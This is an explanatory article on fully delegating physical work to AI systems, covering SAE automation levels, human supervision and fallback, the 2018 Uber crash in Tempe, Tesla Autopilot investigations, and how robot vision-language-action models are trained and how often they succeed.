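# Delegating physical work entirely to AI: what it involves and what it risks

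## What does it mean to delegate a physical task entirely to an AI?

Delegating a physical task entirely to an AI means that a machine carries out the whole task and deals with its own failures, with nobody standing ready to step in. A driverless taxi carrying a passenger across a city works this way, and so would a robot that shelves pallets all night in an empty warehouse. Older industrial robots repeat a programmed motion whatever is in front of them, but AI gives machines some ability to work in places that change from one minute to the next. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, name package delivery, security patrols and care of the elderly among the existing uses, though they admit that the field's name, "embodied AI", is partly a marketing term.

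Taxis and floor scrubbers need a common name for what they do. A spatial workload is a job whose result is a change in the physical world: something moved, made, cleaned, carried, inspected or guarded. (Inspecting and guarding fit a little loosely, since a good night for a guard is one in which nothing changes. But the machine still has to be there, moving about among things it could hit.)

### The loop, and who runs which part of it

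A machine completes a physical task by running a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, a program uses the measurements to choose the next movement, and motors carry it out. The movement slightly changes the surroundings, so the sensors measure again. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in terms from control theory, as an observation, an input to the system, and a "policy", the rule that maps observations to inputs.

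A thermostat also runs a loop like this, so we can't tell from the loop alone whether a task has been delegated. A real robot runs many loops at different speeds. The one that stops its wheels from slipping may repeat hundreds of times a second, while the one that picks the next job may repeat every ten minutes. A person can take part in the slow loop without being involved in the fast one.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work more finely, into four functions that engineers can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. When a car is being parked, a rear camera gathers information, and a sensor that beeps faster as the wall gets closer analyses distance. A system that picks a space and plots a path into it chooses the action, and a steering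 wheel that turns by itself carries it out. Each function can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one machine can combine different levels, so describing how automated it is usually requires a separate answer for each function.

Parasuraman and his co-authors cared about the split because automation, in their words, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A driver whose steering wheel turns itself has the new job of watching the wheel. The four functions don't treat recovery from failures separately, though it matters most for delegation. A machine could perform all four through an ordinary day and still depend on a person when something breaks.

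### Where the driver stops being necessary

Carmakers and regulators have had to be exact about that minute, so the most developed vocabulary comes from road vehicles. The usual reference is J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE that sorts driving automation into six levels. The table follows the wording in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026 edition).

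| Level | What the system does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; it may warn or brake for a moment | Drive |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Supervise all the time, intervene when necessary |
| 2 | Supports steering and speed | Supervise all the time, intervene when necessary |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
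| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Nothing to reduce risk |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions in which humans can drive | Nothing |

For delegation, the step that matters is from level 3 to level 4. A level 3 car already does all of the driving, but it relies on a person for fallback, which means reaching safety when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. SAE International (2016) explained in a note to an earlier edition that driving and fallback are separate functions, and that a system that can do the driving cannot necessarily do the fallback. When a level 3 car needs fallback, it alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, after which the person is responsible for reaching safety. A level 4 car has to be able to reach safety by itself. It may still alert a passenger and offer the controls, but SAE International (2021) noted that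 the passenger need not accept.

Levels 1 and 2 describe assistive tools, which help with a physical task while a person stays responsible for watching them and stepping in. *Driving Automation Definitions* says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Levels 4 and 5 describe full delegation. Level 3 fits neither term well, because the person may stop watching the road but must stay available to take over.

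The operational design domain is the set of places, times and conditions in which the makers intend a machine to work without a person, for instance certain streets, in daylight, without snow. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in that level 4 is limited to such a domain. A slow shuttle that circles one campus can therefore be at level 4 while a far more capable motorway system is at level 3, so the levels are a poor guide to skill. They also do not indicate how safe a system is, and SAE International states that J3016 is a taxonomy and not a safety standard.

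The levels also describe roles rather than behaviour. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver. The same applies to other machines. Someone who walks away from a robot that needs watching has not delegated the task in the sense used here, because the robot still cannot cope alone, and now nobody is there to take over if it fails.

The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a fallback tries to reach. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats SAE's purpose for it, which is to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping on the hard shoulder of a motorway carries different risks from stopping in the middle lane, so the document relates the choice of behaviour to the surroundings and the state of the vehicle. A post from the Stanford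 Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses an ambiguity in how SAE J3016 uses the term.

The idea of a safe state needs even more care outside road traffic. A wheeled warehouse robot stands still when its motors cut out, so stopping works for it as it does for a car. But a drone falls when its motors cut out, and a two-legged robot may topple. A robot arm holding a pan of hot oil can still be dangerous after it stops moving.

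Governments have begun to include the same distinction in binding rules. In August 2026, China's industry ministry released a mandatory standard for level 3 systems, which need a driver ready to take over, and level 4 systems, which don't, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. From July 2027, these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The standard also sets requirements for when and how they carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

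### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of robots and weapons often use three terms for the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches and can intervene. A human out of the loop neither approves the machine's actions nor supervises them.

"On the loop" hides a condition. Let $t_{\text{harm}}$ be the time between the first noticeable sign of trouble and the damage, and $t_{\text{person}}$ the time a person needs to notice, understand and act. The watcher can serve as the fallback only if

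$$t_{\text{person}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Where this fails, the person is nominally on the loop but effectively out of it. The left side also varies, because people are poor at watching a machine that seldom goes wrong.

Under teleoperation, a distant person directly controls the machine's movement. For cars, SAE calls this "remote driving", which Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* describes as taking over the braking, steering and acceleration. Teleoperation is not delegation, even though the driver's seat is empty. Under remote assistance, a distant person gives advice, such as which way to go around a blocked lane, while the machine keeps control of its own movement. This is compatible with full delegation, and the industry relies on it. AVSC (2026), a consortium affiliated with SAE, calls remote assistance an important function for supporting level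 4 and level 5 vehicles and has published guidance on training the people who provide it.

A rough test of whether a task has been fully delegated is what happens when the person assisting remotely doesn't answer. A taxi that gets stuck behind a parked lorry for ten minutes makes its passenger late, but the AI is still doing all the driving. That isn't true if the taxi needs the remote person in order to brake.

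Full delegation also leaves open who sets the goal. Adewumi and colleagues borrow a three-level scale on which a system achieves the objectives it is given (level 1), adapts to changes in its environment (level 2), or develops its own objectives (level 3). They reserve "fully autonomous" for level 3 without responsible human oversight. A driverless taxi that finds its way around roadworks is at level 2, because the passenger still picks the destination. J3016's definition of the driving task, as quoted by ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, similarly covers the "real-time operational and tactical functions" of driving and leaves out strategic ones, such as planning the trip. Adewumi and colleagues' thesis is therefore not directly an argument against driverless taxis, though their demand for responsible human oversight raises the question of who provides it when nobody is watching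 the road.

### Why a physical task is different

Much of this vocabulary would also suit a software agent that answers email. Physical work is harder to delegate, partly because its mistakes are often irreversible. A crushed foot can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. Perlo and colleagues stress that physical systems can do immediate harm, some of it irreversible. Their examples are often small, such as a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

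Some digital actions, such as making a bank transfer or leaking a secret, may be just as hard to reverse as physical ones, and Perlo and colleagues accept that many of the risks of physical AI extend those of ordinary AI. Still, a software developer can often add an undo function or let the agent work on a copy first. A robot builder's closest equivalent to a copy is a simulation, and what a machine learns there does not reliably carry over to real floors and objects, a problem researchers call the reality gap.

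A software agent that is unsure can usually pause safely, but a physical machine may not have time to. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs $v^2/2a \approx 64$ metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². If it hands over to a person who needs five seconds to respond, it travels 150 metres first. Speeds are lower in a warehouse, but a box that slides off a shelf five metres up still lands after $\sqrt{2h/g} \approx 1$ second. These physical limits set a minimum for how much of the fallback the machine must handle itself, whatever the rules on supervision.

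Delegating a physical task can also affect people who never agreed to it. People choose to use a chatbot, but a pedestrian can avoid the driverless cars on her street only by staying at home. Cars are the extreme case. A warehouse operator can shape the operational design domain to suit the machine by training staff, fencing off an aisle or clearing the building at night, but a taxi company can't do this with a city. A cleaning robot in a railway station is closer to the taxi than to the warehouse machine.

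### One pallet, four arrangements

Suppose the job is to move a half-tonne pallet of bottled water from a loading dock to a shelf five metres up. Halfway through the lift, a board in the pallet cracks and the load begins to lean.

| Arrangement | Who senses | Who decides | Who acts | Who handles failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered lift | Worker | Worker | Worker, with the lift supplying the force | Worker, on the spot |
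| Robot under teleoperation | Robot's cameras; the operator interprets the picture | Remote operator | Robot, on the operator's commands | Remote operator, while the link holds |
| Supervised robot | Robot, with a person also watching | Robot, unless the person overrules it | Robot | Supervisor |
| Full delegation | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The powered lift supplies only force, and the worker does everything else. She probably hears the crack. She then stops, looks, lowers the forks and shouts a warning to anyone standing too close.

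Under teleoperation, a person makes the same judgements with less information. The operator sees the lean only if a camera faces it, and may not hear the crack at all. If the wireless link drops, the operator can do nothing, so even a robot otherwise controlled by a person needs a small automatic fallback, typically to stop and hold the load until the link returns.

The supervised robot plans and performs the lift while someone watches with a stop button. That person is on the loop, and the robot is an assistive tool, roughly comparable to a level 2 car. If the robot needed approval before every lift, the person would be in the loop and the work would be much slower. Supervision can work if the load leans for ten seconds before it falls, but if it leans for only one second, the supervisor usually has too little time to stop it. A robot that detected the lean itself and called for help would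 be closer to level 3, and would have to keep the load steady until help came.

Under full delegation, the robot must notice the lean, stop the lift, work out whether lowering the pallet is safer than holding it, keep clear of anyone in the aisle, and then report the fault. The task is still fully delegated if a technician comes forty minutes later to restack the bottles, provided the load has been on the floor in the meantime. If the load stayed tilted over an open aisle until she arrived, she was the fallback and the task was not fully delegated.

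## How does full delegation differ from using an assistive tool?

An assistive tool that does most of a job leaves a person responsible for the result but takes away the activity that kept them alert and in practice. Someone supervising a pallet robot has almost nothing to do until a board in the pallet cracks, and then has only a second or two to respond correctly. Under full delegation, the supervisor no longer has to step in, so the machine must do whatever they would have done.

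### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the supervisor's position is awkward. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued from earlier studies and reported no new experiment.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. The operators then mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

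Taking over requires practice, which an operator no longer gets once the work is automated. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have slipped back to novice level. She also takes over when something is probably already wrong, so she may struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

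An operator who takes over from automation also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once doesn't have that time. Deeper knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback, and Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

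Watching a machine work is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice if it stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators are also poorly placed to judge a computer's decisions as they happen if the company installed it because it makes better and faster decisions than they do.

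Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The specific half-hour limit for watching an uneventful display shouldn't be applied to drivers, since a road changes far more. But the rest of the argument depends on how rarely a person must step in and how quickly they must do it, so it applies to cars and warehouse robots as much as to chemical plants.

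### What happens when experimenters make the automation fail

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this by having people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next) took longer to make decisions. How much control people had kept made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. This shift can happen long before people's skills decay.

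A later meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss critically, pooled 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. It ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and ranked the outcomes by their statistically significant differences. It then compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is +1 when they agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

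| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to go with better routine performance and worse recovery from failures. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures measure how consistently the rankings agreed, so a $\tau$ of −0.34 doesn't measure how many seconds or errors a failure added. The analysts used ranks because few of the original papers reported ordinary effect sizes.

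The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the added automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. There $\tau$ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery. Its direction is plausible, though, since a person who has to choose each action has a reason to keep track of the situation.

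Most of this evidence comes from screens and simulators. Li, Wickens and colleagues came closer to warehouse work by studying how people controlled a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations. An early version of their study seems to appear in the meta-analysis, where more automation went with better routine performance, lower workload and poorer situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex real systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, who had only just learned the task and may not perform as professionals would. The three experiments with experts didn't show a clearly different pattern, but three is a small number. The laboratory evidence gives good reason to expect trouble at handovers, though it is a poor basis for estimating how many accidents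 will follow.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, left an unusually exact record of a person failing to take over from a machine in time. Uber was testing a modified Volvo on a public road at night, with software doing all the driving on a mapped route. Uber was trying to build a driverless car, but the test vehicle still relied on an employee in the driver's seat to watch and take over if needed. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

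The times below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
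| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and begins to suppress braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan for gradual slowing | Looking at the road |
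| 0.02 | Hands over control as the operator steers | Turns the wheel left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but it never identified that she was crossing the road. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. Uber had also not designed it to predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross.

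Uber's rules for emergency braking then took up most of the remaining time. The company was worried about false alarms, so it made the software delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require more than 7 m/s² of deceleration, or a faster build-up than 5 m/s³. The operator got no alert when this delay began. After the delay, the software could brake up to those limits only if that would prevent the collision, and it could not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so it could not have reached the permitted maximum in the last 1.2 seconds even without the delay.

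The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed ideal sensors, but in a British research centre's track test, the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed a great deal.

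The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including for 26.5 seconds at the same part of the road on the previous lap. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It gave the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and an Arizona court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

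The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. One crash can't prove that diagnosis, and streaming a show at the wheel is a choice as well as a lapse of attention. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier. Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars and rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators. The problem isn't limited to cars, since the NTSB also pointed to evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship.

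### Autopilot and the attention of ordinary drivers

Uber trained its operators for three weeks and paid them to watch its self-driving cars. Tesla owners who use Autopilot, a level 2 system, have a similar job without that training or pay.

According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 956 crashes in its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and set aside more than half for reasons such as missing data or another party's fault. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the car hit something. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports 13 fatal crashes.

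NHTSA found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it, because it was easy to switch on and controlled much of the driving, but did too little to check that they were paying attention. The crash counts show how supervision fails, but without a matched comparison of distance driven, they can't show whether drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 that covered every model with Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The remedy was largely a software update, and 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received it by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

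It is much less clear whether the update solved the problem. In its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla that it was investigating how well the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera, they could not find a difference in when the driver warnings began before and after the update.

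NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. In March 2026 it upgraded that separate investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

Cars have continued to crash with driver assistance switched on. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a motorway in Missouri. Tesla confirmed in a filing that driver assistance was on, but that alone doesn't establish what caused the crash or where the driver was looking.

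Tesla also has a product with no place for a supervising driver, the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The company began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened a review of how Tesla certified them. A passenger in a Cybercab can't take over the driving, so the car needs another fallback for situations where a driver using Autopilot would take over.

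### Is partial automation worse than either extreme?

In the experiments, recovery from a failure tended to get worse as automation increased, with no low point in the middle of the range tested. That range did not include full delegation, because even at the highest levels of automation, a person was given back control after the failure. The experiments therefore don't support, as a general rule, the conclusion people often draw from cases like these, that partial automation is the worst option and a machine should do either very little of a task or all of it.

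Some experiments favour partial automation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while a pilot controlled weapon release. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation, and manual control produced more tracking error than either automated condition. For driving, Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies finding a marked increase in glances away from the road.

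A little arithmetic helps to separate the comparisons. Suppose a machine needs rescuing $f$ times per hour, a supervisor misses a share $m$ of those occasions, and every miss causes an accident. The accident rate is then

$$f \times m.$$

Without a supervisor, the same machine has $f$ accidents per hour. Since $m$ can't exceed 1, removing a supervisor who catches any errors makes the machine less safe, unless she was introducing errors of her own.

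Partial automation can be more dangerous than manual work. In an invented example, a machine needs human intervention once every 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses one case in 50, which causes one accident per 50,000 hours. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, but the supervisor gets so bored that she misses half the cases, so there is now one accident per 20,000 hours. If manual work causes one accident per 30,000 hours, improving the machine has turned a system that was safer than manual work into one that is more dangerous. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, but real miss rates may rise much less steeply than in this example.

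How partial automation compares with full delegation depends on what designers do differently when no supervisor is available. Uber treated its operator as the main safeguard in an emergency and accepted weak automatic braking. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency to prevent interference and could keep Volvo's emergency braking switched on. That option had little to do with how alert the operator was. Partial automation is most likely to be worse than full delegation when a company leaves out a workable automatic fallback because a person is supervising.

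### Where a human monitor does help

Bainbridge saw some value in human supervision. She thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time, but much less effective under time pressure. She recommended automatic shutdown when shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown can work if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator finds out what is wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

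A cleaning robot that meets an unfamiliar obstacle can stop, send a picture to a person, and wait a minute for an answer. Much remote assistance works like this. Human review also works well for steps that can be undone, such as sorting boxes. A person can check the robot's plan before it starts, and if she misses a mistake, the robot can usually move the boxes back.

Low speed also helps, though partly because it limits the damage when supervision fails. Tesla's "actually smart summon" lets someone move a car a short distance with a phone app while watching it continuously. CNA reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026, after linking it mainly to minor property damage, with no reported injuries. Supervised cars had hit parked vehicles, garage doors and gates, often early in a session when the user's view or awareness was limited.

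In favourable cases, the machine can hold a safe state while the person works out what has happened, or the person can undo the damage afterwards. It also helps a great deal if the machine detects its own faults and signals them clearly, so that nobody has to watch it for hours. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. The person still needs enough recent practice to know what to do.

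A machine that can notice a fault, reach a safe state and wait for help can already do most of what full delegation requires. Human help is therefore most reliable when it is not needed urgently.

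## What must a machine do to finish a physical job without help?

To finish a physical job without help, a machine has to choose the next step, turn camera images into movement, and keep that movement on course when it meets resistance. It also has to notice when a step has failed and correct it. The best published systems can fold shirts and unload a dishwasher, but they still fail far too often to be left unattended for a night shift.

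### From an instruction to a motor command

Robot builders often divide control among programs that run at different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a system with three. If someone asks the robot to unload a dishwasher, a slow planner interprets the request and the scene and produces smaller goals, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. A faster program converts the current goal and the sensor readings into target positions for every joint 200 times a second. A motor controller adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second to keep the robot upright when it lifts a stack of bowls.

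The program in the middle is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds models for many kinds of robot. The model has about five billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Roughly four billion belong to a Google model that had already learned from images and text, so π0.7 didn't have to learn what a fridge looks like from robot data. Another 860 million form an "action expert", which generates the movements.

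π0.7 outputs movement in chunks of 50 steps, or one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and the model then plans again from fresh images. A planner supplies the current step in words, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can add a picture of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, which helps because the words don't specify how to grip the handle.

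Planning in chunks makes movement smoother, but the model can't react to anything that happens until the current chunk ends. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google DeepMind model to the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, uses chunks of 1.6 seconds and finishes each one before replanning. A glass that slides off a 90-centimetre-high worktop reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so it could land before the robot replans.

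The motor controller reacts much sooner but has much less information. Figure's has only ten million parameters and receives joint positions and body motion but no camera images, so it can correct a stumble but can't detect that a plate is still dirty. In *CLIFT*, the vision-language-action model sets the angles of the arms and hands but gives the legs little more than a speed and a direction, and the controller works out the footwork. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such arrangements depend on the assembled robot responding to the controller as expected. A loose joint can therefore cause a good plan to fail.

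Longer jobs also require memory, since a robot that forgets which shelves it has wiped may wipe them again. π0.7 receives up to six past images from each camera, one second apart. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described a longer-term memory for tasks that take more than ten minutes. Google DeepMind has the planner track progress. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

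### How the models learn

Vision-language-action models learn mostly by imitation. A person controls a robot by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images and the movements. For the G1, *Compositional Humanoid Manipulation through Isomorphic Teleoperation and Independent Skill Routing* (2026) describes a wearable frame with a sensor at each of 14 arm joints. When the wearer bends an elbow, the robot bends the matching elbow.

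Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next chunk of movement, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has recently sensed, $C_t$ is the instruction with any other context, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the recordings. The formula rewards resemblance to the recordings and has no term for whether the shirt ended up folded. A small error can also put the robot in a position that no demonstrator recorded, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

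Demonstrators also do the same task differently. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averages their movements will hit the cup. π0.7's action expert is designed to handle such alternatives by starting from random numbers and refining them into one movement. Ai and colleagues also label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, they request quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, they trained models on progressively larger sets of demonstrations, whose average quality fell as the sets grew. Models trained with the labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse.

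Reinforcement learning rewards a robot for how well an attempt turned out, which imitation does not. Physical Intelligence's Recap method starts with demonstrations, adds human corrections, and then lets the robot improve from its own attempts. The company reports that Recap more than doubled output per hour on some of its hardest tasks and could cut failure rates by half or more. It ran the resulting model for a whole day making espresso. Practice on a real robot is slow, though, and a robot will break some glasses while learning to handle them.

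Training in simulation is faster than training on a real robot, and it breaks nothing. Figure trained its motor controller entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments in parallel and over 1,000 hours of human movement for the controller to copy. At real-time speed, that many environments would provide about 23 years of practice every hour. Figure also varied the simulated conditions at random, a technique called domain randomisation. Engineers typically vary properties such as friction, weight and motor delay, hoping that the real robot will behave like one of the many simulated versions used in training.

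Training in simulation suits balance and walking, because the simulator mostly has to represent the robot, whose makers know its dimensions and motors. A crumpled shirt or a half-torn cardboard flap is much harder to simulate accurately. A model that practises on simulated cotton may learn to exploit quirks in the simulation that don't exist in real cotton. This is one reason companies still pay people to fold real laundry by remotely controlling a robot's arms.

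### Why physical data are scarce

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody has a comparable archive of the joint movements and grip forces involved in washing up. Recording an hour of robot demonstration takes an hour of somebody's time, plus a robot, a room, and someone to put the dirty dishes back between attempts.

One of the largest collections of real-world recordings to date belongs to Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model cited in *ActionCodec2* (2026). Its developers advertise more than 100,000 hours, which would take a single robot working round the clock over 11 years to produce. Developers of driverless cars can collect data more easily because people already drive, and their cars can record them. There is no similar fleet of robot arms that people already operate in kitchens.

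Recordings from one robot may not suit another, because robot arms differ in length, weight and joints. Ai and colleagues had a model fold shirts with a heavy two-armed industrial robot, although all its folding data came from other robots, mostly small, light ones. People operating the small robot had often tilted its gripper to pin the cloth against the table. The model instead lowered the large robot's gripper vertically, which suited that robot's longer arms better. If this kind of transfer proves dependable, companies could collect data on cheap robots and use it on expensive ones.

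Developers also supplement their data with failed attempts, videos of people doing chores, and images from the web. Parada reports that the smallest of DeepMind's new models can usually adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. That makes it cheaper to start using a robot, but it is little evidence of how the robot will handle events that occur once in 10,000 jobs, since 200 examples will rarely include any.

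### How often the robots succeed

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks from its training data. For new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot, the rate falls to between 60 and 80 per cent. The shirt-folding robot succeeded in 80 per cent of its attempts, and ten people controlling the same robot remotely succeeded in 80.6 per cent of theirs. These operators averaged 375 hours of teleoperation across all robots but had never folded a shirt with this one, so the result doesn't show the robot folds as well as a person using their own hands.

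It is also hard to tell which tasks are new. Physical Intelligence's best-known example is a robot that puts a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded 5 per cent of the time without guidance and 95 per cent with human guidance. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data contained two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. The data also included recordings of a different arm opening an air-fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is quite close to the supposedly new task. Ai and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain what is "unseen" in such a large collection.

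For delegation, the coaching matters more than the novelty, because a robot that needs someone to talk it through each step still depends on human help. Ai and colleagues then trained a planner on the coaching sessions. When the planner gave the instructions instead of a person, the robot did about as well on five tasks as it had with human coaching.

Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, vary more from task to task. The table's figures come from the company's charts, as reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

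| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with simple grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
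| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

One robot hand succeeded 92 per cent of the time at unscrewing a bulb but only 36 per cent at screwing one in, probably because the thread has to line up first. The simple grippers generally did better than the five-fingered hands, though on different tasks. A humanoid hand may be a disadvantage for a job that needs only gripping and placing.

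Speed matters too. Parada concedes the robots need to move faster, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes them pausing over movements that people make without thinking. Figure's robot moves parts from containers into trolleys in a car plant, but a BMW logistics executive said the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

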